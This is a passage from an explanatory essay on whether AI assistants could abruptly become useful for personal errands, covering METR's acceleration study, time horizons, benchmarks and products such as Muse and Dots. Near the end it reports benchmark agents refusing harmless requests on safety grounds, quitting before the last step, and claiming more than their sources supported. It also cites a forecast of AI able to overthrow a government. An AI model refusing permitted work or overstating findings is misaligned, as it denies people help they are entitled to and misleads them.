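A loop that passes the threshold might later fall back below it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would surge while the first process was improving, then stall because the second was not. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity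 can at most double its efficiency, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it is.

A shortage of computing power may also slow the loop, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in its author's forecast. No one has seen what happens when there is far more talent than computing power, so the process could fizzle out or "go vertical".

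The loop might also work for some abilities and not for others. AI could get very good at optimising code, proving theorems and other tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the loop may need no other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" abilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. The difference could matter a lot to Ruth, because a company's AI might double its research speed several times without learning anything about what makes two strangers become friends.

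Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar unevenness in its own research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Anthropic regards this weakness as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its successor alone.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

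The most detailed outside study of the loop at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

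METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the test index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's main findings at length.

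The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure of 1.4 is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

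Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

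Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because the staff put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up each employee speeds up the whole company by less.

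*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If algorithms improved 25% faster and made up 70% of progress, the total would speed up by 17.5%. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far higher, so either the gains grew quickly or one of the estimates is wrong.

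Outsiders cannot settle which, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster.

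That concern is reasonable, but readers must still take the conclusion largely on trust. METR did depart from the company's public account, though. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

METR's figure could be too high even if all the hidden evidence is sound. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The figure could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen again recently and more automation may be on the way. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and its understanding of the possible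 bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Fast progress, but still no large jump

If METR is right, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one year. That would put it one year ahead of its old trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. The gain was also spread over several models, so Anthropic's progress was very fast but not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

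The same goes for the most prominent candidate for a recent jump, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* is right, the model is about six months ahead of trend. A commenter objects that Opus 4.7, a later Anthropic model, continued the earlier trend, and suspects that Mythos was a one-time gain from training a larger model.

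A doubled pace also does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the simple model with a − b = 0.2, research speed doubles only after five doublings of ability. But a useful new tool could also double the pace once, with no further rise. Telling the two apart would require holding the number of staff and chips fixed and checking whether the pace kept rising, which no AI company is likely to do. METR's findings therefore do not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who put the loop below its threshold in September. The two studies are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

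METR's findings on unreleased models matter more for someone like Ruth. It identified three that had finished training between July and October. Excluding such models lowered the estimated acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.7. If Anthropic kept the first two to itself and released only the third, its researchers would see three steps while the public saw one. A release decision could therefore make the ability to solve people's problems arrive suddenly for users.

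### Christiano's predictions in November 2026

Later that month Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, which appear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it begins to automate AI research. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an even shorter timescale for the worst case. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary that, on the current path, there is a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

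His main example is mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued in the second lecture that AI had helped bring about more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. But it also attracts more money and attention, because automating AI research is a major goal of the companies involved.

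If he is right about October, mathematics made about ten years of progress in a month. If a single advance had caused all of it, AI Impacts would record a moderate jump, though counting theorems is a poor way to measure progress in mathematics. There was also plenty of warning, since AI had come within a point of Olympiad gold two years earlier and had won it the following summer.

Zvi does not see this as a reversal by Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress. Apart from the timing, he finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano still expects a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next, and a gradualist can expect that loop to run quickly.

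Christiano's old test of a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. The new forecast is harder to reconcile with a slow takeoff by that test. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled in the next, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. Yudkowsky's expectation that output would stay on trend almost until the end would have been more accurate.

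That applies only to the one-in-three case. If the loop takes several more years to speed up, or if factories and markets respond slowly, output could still complete its four-year doubling first. Christiano's forecast also overlaps with METR's evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents it as one of the two most prominent reactions to METR's report, so counting both as separate evidence of acceleration would count some of the same data twice.

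## How steady progress can produce sudden usefulness

An assistant could go from useless to useful for Ruth within a year or two, even if the AI behind it had been improving at a steady rate. To get her deposit back, the assistant has to read the lease, find the right photographs, pick the rule that applies, work out the sum, write to the landlord at his current address, notice his reply, and so on through the court's forms. Suppose this takes twenty steps, and Ruth gets her money only if every one goes right.

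### Twenty steps in a row

If the assistant gets each step right with probability r, and the errand has n steps, then:

chance that the whole errand succeeds = r^n

If the assistant gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of completing all twenty steps of Ruth's errand is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or only about 12%. That chance rises to 36% at 95% per step, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%.

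Now suppose the assistant gets 40% of steps wrong at first, and its error rate halves every year. If Ruth tries it each spring, her chance of success is about 1 in 27,000 the first time, then 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. She might give up after the second spring and hear from a friend three years later that it usually works, even though the AI improved at the same rate throughout.

The formula makes two assumptions that are too simple. It assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next, and that no error can be undone.

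An assistant that checks its work can often recover from errors. If a letter it sent to an old address comes back, it can look up the new address and resend it. The table shows how often the twenty-step errand succeeds if the assistant notices and fixes some of its errors.

| Each step right first time | Repairs no errors | Repairs half | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
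| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

Better checking alone could raise the assistant's success rate from 12% to 82%, even if it got no better at doing any step the first time. A test that scored only first attempts at single steps would not show this improvement.

Some errors can't be fixed, though. If the assistant accepts an offer of $200 on Ruth's behalf, noticing the mistake the next day may not help. Tests of AI contain few steps like that. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists caveats that METR's researchers gave about their own tasks, including that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake and none involve dealing with another agent. Ruth's assistant, by contrast, has to deal with a landlord who wants to keep the money.

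Errors also cluster. Suppose the assistant understands tenancy law in nine cities out of ten and gets everything wrong in the tenth. Each step still goes right 90% of the time on average, and so does the whole errand. Real systems seem to fall between this case and one where each step fails independently. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

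When an assistant succeeds at some tasks more reliably than others, trying again helps less than its average success rate suggests. If every task were a coin toss, three tries would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If a third of tasks always work, a third never do and the rest are coin tosses, the average is still 50%, but three tries succeed only 62.5% of the time, and no number of tries raises that above two thirds. Someone whose task is in the third that never work would see no improvement until a new model could do that kind of task.

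### Steep tests and a smooth index

AI test scores have followed the same pattern. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all the games, but the best AI at the time scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to the foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

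The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests, rose much more steadily. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimates of 14 or 15 points a year for the trend since 2024. In the six months in which the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to nearly two thirds, the index would normally have gained 7 or 8 points.

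The same progress could be both gradual and sudden. A model scores near zero on a test that is much too hard for it and near 100% on one that is much too easy. In between, a small gain in ability can change the score a lot. Suppose each one-point gain in ability doubles a model's odds of solving a game in ARC-AGI-3. Starting at 0.5%, the first four points would raise its score to 7%, and the next four to 56%. Nobody has shown that ARC-AGI-3 scores follow this curve, but steady progress could produce a rise of about that size.

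People who design tests also choose tasks that current AI fails, because they would learn little from tasks it already passes. Scores on new tests therefore tend to start near the bottom of the scale and eventually reach the top. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes AI mastering tests almost as soon as they appear, after which somebody writes a harder test whose scores nobody can compare with the old ones. Averaging over many tests smooths out these leaps. If 24 tests each went from 0 to 100% in a different month, their average would rise by about 4 points a month for two years.

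Pass marks have a similar effect. At the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's silver-medal score was one point short of gold. For Ruth, passing means that the court accepts her claim.

The score can depend heavily on the software around the model. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. That was 37 points higher than the same model scored with the first harness that day.

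AI may still have made a real leap at this kind of game. Developers had a reason to train for the test once it was public, and a leap could look the same on a graph as steady progress through the steep part of a test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for heat. If he is right, a smooth line on an index does not prove that ability rose smoothly.

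Progress on Epoch's index sped up once, in about April 2024, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score then rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, so the earlier rate must have been about 8 points a year. A year after the change, the index would have been about 7 points above its old trend, or a little under one year of progress at the old rate. This is far less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

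The index may be speeding up again. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic's version has accelerated more, probably with help from AI in the company's research. But Zvi points out that, looking only at public models, one could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos Preview.

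### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do is METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would. In its announcement of the paper, METR says agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

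*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon's rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Recent estimates put its doubling time at about four months.

This fits well with the steady rise of Epoch's index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a linear rise in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times and becomes eight times as long.

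To see what this would mean for a single task, suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. Its chance of success is then:

chance of success = 0.5^(length of task ÷ 50% time horizon)

On a task that takes a person eight hours, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed 0.4% of the time. If the horizon doubled every four months, the chance would be 6% after four months, 25% after eight, 50% after a year and 71% after sixteen months. The horizon keeps doubling at the same rate throughout, but someone who cares only about that task would see the agent go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

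Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved steadily would seem to advance quickly from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks and then slow down.

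### Half the time or four times in five

A 50% chance of success is too low for most errands. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. If failure were equally likely in every hour, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so the ratio was a quarter or less.

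An agent that must succeed more reliably can handle only much shorter tasks. On the same assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR has not published a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the 12-hour estimate of its horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.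 In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, so an eight-hour task could be within it or beyond it.

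On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

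That is faster than Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, expected. In January she guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, a working week. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that by March her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She seems to have been right that they were too conservative, though the comparison is loose because the new tasks differ from the old ones.

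### Real work is harder than the tests

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The figures that AI companies have begun to publish from their own research are much lower than METR's.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By early in the year, models could already complete tasks that take a person several hours at least half the time on METR's tests. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

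Naam compares these results with the benchmarks at 80% success. He puts the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolated from index scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and he notes that someone who knows it might be up to ten times as fast. Even a full tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long.

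So an agent that can do a day's work in a test may be reliable for only a quarter of an hour in an office. That delays the moment when Ruth could leave her case to it. If real errands are harder than tests by a constant factor, the rise will come later but be just as steep. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam thinks it is, the rise will also be slower.

### The weakest skill

People who expect a jump sometimes point out that AI's skills are uneven. To replace a person at a task, a system has to be good enough at everything the task requires. By the time it is good enough at its weakest skill, it will be far better than people at others. In AI Impacts' example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road may be much better than any person at noticing bicycles. Cyclists might then suddenly become much safer when such cars become common.

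Suppose that Ruth's case needs legal research, clear writing and good judgement about which offers to accept, and that a competent lawyer scores 50 at each. The assistant scores 80 at research, 70 at writing and 20 at judgement, and gains 10 points a year in all three. After three years its judgement reaches 50, and Ruth can leave the case to it. By then it scores 110 at research and 100 at writing, so when it can first replace her lawyer, it is already much better than a lawyer at most of the job.

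Judgement seems to be a weak skill for current AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models.

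AI Impacts replies that people are rarely replaced all at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation won't suddenly improve when computers start driving. Ruth could use the assistant for research and writing from the start and judge the offers herself, which would give her most of the benefit three years early. AI Impacts also points out that one kind of process often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare, so uneven skills can't often cause them.

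It concedes an exception, because a person can't use all of a machine's strengths. A computer that reacts quickly but steers badly can't make a human driver react faster. Something similar would happen if Ruth had to supervise the assistant. If checking each step took her three minutes, a twenty-step errand would take an hour of her time, however fast the assistant was. She would spend an hour to recover $1,200 but probably not to recover $15 from a parking company. Once she no longer had to check, the small claims would become worth making.

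A comment under Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes the same difference for companies. A system that succeeds half the time can be transformative if someone reviews its work and keeps the successes, but disastrous if the results go straight to customers. The commenter estimates that unreviewed results need to be 95% to 99.9% reliable, depending on the field.

### Thresholds that developers can and can't see

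AI Impacts also replies to arguments from thresholds that higher spending can offset much of the gain from crossing one. Better boats may suddenly make it possible to reach the next island, but if people know the island is valuable, they will spend heavily to get there. Similarly, if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, makers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one that fast. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay so much more that they would see no great jump in value for money.

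This works best when everyone can see the threshold. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when driverless cars were well behind schedule, argues that some problems become apparent only gradually. Developers had to get cars to stay in their lanes before they could discover the problems caused by emergency crews, by people who put traffic cones on the bonnet to confuse the car, and by wet concrete, which one car drove into. A company can't pay to overcome the last obstacle until it knows what the obstacle is. Similarly, the errand that Ruth thinks has twenty steps may have twenty-three.

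The assistant's price may not rise as much as its value either. If several companies reach the threshold at about the same time, competition could keep the assistant cheap, and Ruth would receive most of the gain.

### What this does to premise 1

Showing that AI improves smoothly is not enough to refute premise 1, that the ability arrives suddenly. Ruth notices whether the assistant finishes her errand but never sees its underlying error rate, so the ability can arrive suddenly for her even if that rate falls steadily.

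But the overnight argument depends on the assistant becoming able enough for nearly everyone at once, and people need different levels of ability. Suppose that each person wants an 80% chance of success, and that the share of steps that go wrong halves every year. The assistant would become good enough at five-step errands about two years before twenty-step errands, and hundred-step errands would take more than two years longer. Each user might remember a particular month when the assistant started to work, but across a city those months would be spread over years.

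Many errands could become worth handing over at about the same time if models were failing at them for the same reason. If poor judgement spoils Ruth's claim, her neighbour's dispute with an insurer and a stranger's tax return, a model with good enough judgement could make all three worth handing over in the same week. One change to how the software managed what the model kept in view gave GPT-6 Astra an extra 37 points on ARC-AGI-3, and the change helped across a set of different games. The case for sudden usefulness is strongest where a single weakness makes models fail at many kinds of problem.

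## Which personal problems an assistant could solve

Even an assistant that almost never makes a mistake on a computer might not fix what is wrong in Ruth's life. Premise 3 of the overnight argument is that people's problems are of a kind the assistant can fix quickly. Before asking how quickly, we need to know which of them it can fix at all.

General-purpose personal problem solving means taking a problem from any area of a person's life and bringing about a result that the person accepts as a fix. This requires more than answering questions. For example, if Ruth is in a dispute with her landlord over carpet stains, a correct answer about the stains doesn't help her until someone writes to the landlord.

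Solving personal problems is also different from doing a job. A tax adviser sees the same kind of problem hundreds of times a year, and an employer or a client decides what counts as finished. Ruth has a deposit, a headache and an empty weekend, and nobody has written down a good outcome for any of them. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from about early 2025, gives the example of planning a child's summer. Someone has to find out what the child likes, which camps have places and when friends, relatives and carers are free, and keep track of hundreds of constraints.

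An assistant that solves personal problems is also different from AGI. An AGI without a body couldn't mend a pipe or make someone's husband apologise, and an assistant might sort out most people's bills without being able to do original physics.

### Six parts of a fix

Fixing a personal problem can involve up to six things:

1. Noticing that there is a problem.
2. Diagnosing it, which means finding out what causes it.
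3. Choosing among aims, when the person could want more than one outcome.
4. Acting through a computer.
5. Acting in the physical world.
6. Getting other people to agree or change.

Few problems need all six parts, but a problem stays unfixed until somebody has done every part it needs. The thought experiment skips the first part by having people describe their problems to the assistant. Someone who has overpaid for insurance for years without noticing wouldn't think to describe that problem.

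The table shows which of the six parts the limited version of the assistant could do for each of eight common problems. "Yes" means it could do that part in a typical case, if it were skilled and had access to the person's accounts. A dash means the problem doesn't usually need that part. The ratings are rough judgements, and several are debatable.

| Problem | Notice | Diagnose | Choose an aim | Act by computer | Act physically | Get others to agree or change |
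|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong bill | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Usually |
| A tax form | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| A leaking pipe | Rarely | Partly | – | Yes | No | Usually |
| Chronic pain | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Debt | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Partly |
| A failing marriage | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | No |
| Loneliness | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
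| Not knowing what to do with one's life | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | – |

### Problems it can finish

Filling in a tax form is the personal problem an assistant is best suited to solve, because employers and banks already hold most of the numbers, the rules are public, and many tax offices accept the form online. The exceptions are cases where facts are missing. For example, however well an assistant reasons, it can't work out the earnings of someone who was paid in cash all year and kept no receipts.

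A wrong bill is nearly as easy to fix if the company has no reason to defend it. If the water company charges Ruth $340 instead of $34 because somebody misplaced a decimal point, the assistant can compare the bill with earlier ones and ask for a correction. But if the company believes she used the water, the bill becomes a dispute like the one over her deposit.

### Problems it can only advance

If a pipe leaks, the assistant can recognise a failed joint from a photograph, talk the user through shutting off the water, and book a plumber. That prevents most of the damage but doesn't fix the pipe. The assistant can't do the repair itself, but by explaining each step it may let some users do it without a plumber. Those instructions won't help someone who can't kneel to reach the pipe.

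Chronic pain is harder because diagnosing it may require an examination, and doctors sometimes can't find the cause even after a thorough one. The assistant can keep a pain diary, look for patterns, suggest what to ask a specialist and book the appointment. But if the best treatment is six months of exercises, the patient still has to do them.

An assistant could solve only part of a debt problem. Suppose someone owes $8,000 on a credit card that charges 2% a month. The interest is $160 a month and they can spare only $100, so the debt grows. The assistant finds $80 a month of subscriptions and insurance to cut. At $180 a month the debt shrinks, but it takes more than nine years to clear. If the lender agrees to halve the interest rate, it takes about five. The assistant can make a good case for a lower rate, but the lender may still refuse. And if selling the car would clear the debt sooner,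 only the debtor can decide whether that is worth it.

If Ruth is lonely, the assistant can find a choir that meets near her flat on Tuesdays and sign her up, but she still has to go, and keep going after an awkward first evening.

A failing marriage has most of these difficulties at once. The assistant probably hears only one side. A husband might tell his assistant that his wife has become cold, while she tells hers that he never listens. His assistant could help him see her point of view or write an apology that he means. But if he wants to save the marriage and she wants to leave, no outcome can solve the problem for both.

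This obstacle, like the quarrel over the carpet, remains even in the strong version of the thought experiment. The strong assistant could satisfy both spouses only by changing what one of them wants. Many people would say that changing a spouse in this way is closer to replacing that person than to repairing the marriage.

### A problem that nobody else can fix

For someone who doesn't know what to do with their life, choosing an aim is nearly the whole problem. The assistant can describe a nurse's typical week, work out whether the person could afford to retrain, and arrange a few days on a ward. It can also simply tell them to become a nurse.

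For most of history, people have let others settle this question. Parents chose their children's trades and religious orders assigned their members' work, and many people were content with what was chosen for them. So someone else can supply an answer, but it fixes the problem only if the person comes to accept it as their own. A friend's advice has the same limitation, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove it. Better advice might be easier to accept, but a very persuasive assistant might get people to accept almost anything, so their acceptance would be poor evidence that it had helped them.

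So premise 3 is false if it means the assistant can fix every personal problem. Its defender could make the weaker claim that the assistant could solve many problems and make progress on most of the others. How much such an assistant would change depends on how often real agents complete their tasks and how many of people's problems resemble the tax form.

### Personal agents in autumn 2026

Several firms sold or gave away early versions of the limited assistant in autumn 2026. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) describes such a helper, one that handles tedious personal tasks, as a long-standing dream of Silicon Valley.

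Meta released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September. It is free up to a weekly limit. According to Mint's *I tried Meta's Muse AI agent*, Muse operates a virtual computer in the cloud for each user, with its own files and web browser. Users can also connect their email and calendar.

Muse did well at noticing problems that its reviewers hadn't raised, which a chatbot that waits for questions would have missed. Mint's reviewer let it read her email, and it found a dentist bill she had forgotten. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, it pointed out an unopened message from the power company about checking the reviewer's solar panels, then drafted a reply for approval.

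Muse also finished some errands. After Mint's reviewer logged in to a complicated childcare-booking site, Muse reserved her preferred sitters for four dates while she made lunch. The Week's *Muse* relays a New York Times writer's account of having the assistant phone his dental insurer. It gave his member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and then transferred him to the representative, as he had asked. This saved him the wait but did not shorten the queue.

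Muse failed at other errands. When Mint's reviewer asked whether her gym rewarded members for referring friends, Muse reported a 50% discount from a different gym on the other side of the country. In PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*, Muse struggled with all three of the basic errands tested. PYMNTS blamed the setup more than the AI's reasoning. The tester had to share passwords through a secure link and connect apps one at a time, and the checkout still didn't go through.

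Some companies do not want agents on their sites. The Week reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its store, citing security and privacy, but a Bloomberg columnist suspected that Amazon would rather have people use its own shopping bot. An assistant may therefore need a store's permission even to buy a kettle.

OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained*, they run on GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no task, it looks through connected apps for useful things to do, but it cannot send messages or change anything in that mode. The agents stumbled a few times during OpenAI's live demonstration.

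Google and Apple are putting similar abilities into phones. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes Google's plan for its Gemini AI to order food, book rides and fill shopping baskets across supported Android apps. Apple's new Siri, introduced in June, can search a user's messages and email, draft replies and act across several apps. Both companies have announced these features, but the announcements are little evidence of how often the errands succeed.

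OpenClaw, a free agent with public source code, gives users more control. People can run it on their own hardware and connect it to their email, calendar and files. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes a consultant in Bengaluru who uses it to summarise his email and is building a module to remind him which groceries are about to expire. His OpenClaw can also vacuum particular rooms, so an assistant that acts through a computer can do physical work if the home has a machine it can control. MK also lists Google's Gemini Spark among the agents that read email and fill shopping baskets.

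### How often agents finish

A reviewer who tries an agent on five errands can show that it sometimes works, but not how often. Researchers have built larger tests to measure this, and each emphasizes different parts of solving a problem.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. The software blocked only the final request in each task, so that no real order went through. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Agents made errors, ran into websites' bot checks, refused harmless requests on safety grounds, or stopped just before the final step.

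The newest of these tests, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is less demanding about the agent's clicking and more demanding about whether the result is useful. It has 77 requests, such as finding a bag for under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Many different bags could be right, so the researchers set standards in advance instead of a single correct answer. Some standards cover needs a user might not mention, such as preparing for the cold when moving from Florida to Minnesota.

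Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks, or about 55%. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32% of attempts passed. Even the best agents lost most of their marks on research, often because they claimed more than the cited web page supported. Cheaper agents more often missed needs that the user hadn't stated.

Huang and colleagues also rescored the same finished work 30 days later, and the average score had fallen from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the web had changed. A good plan for Ruth's weekend may not work for a weekend next month.

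### Why a half-finished task can score well

A test can report how many tasks an agent finished, or how far it got on average, and the two numbers can differ widely. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, reports both. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses using receipts scattered across an email account, a bank account and an old report, while new emails change what it should do.

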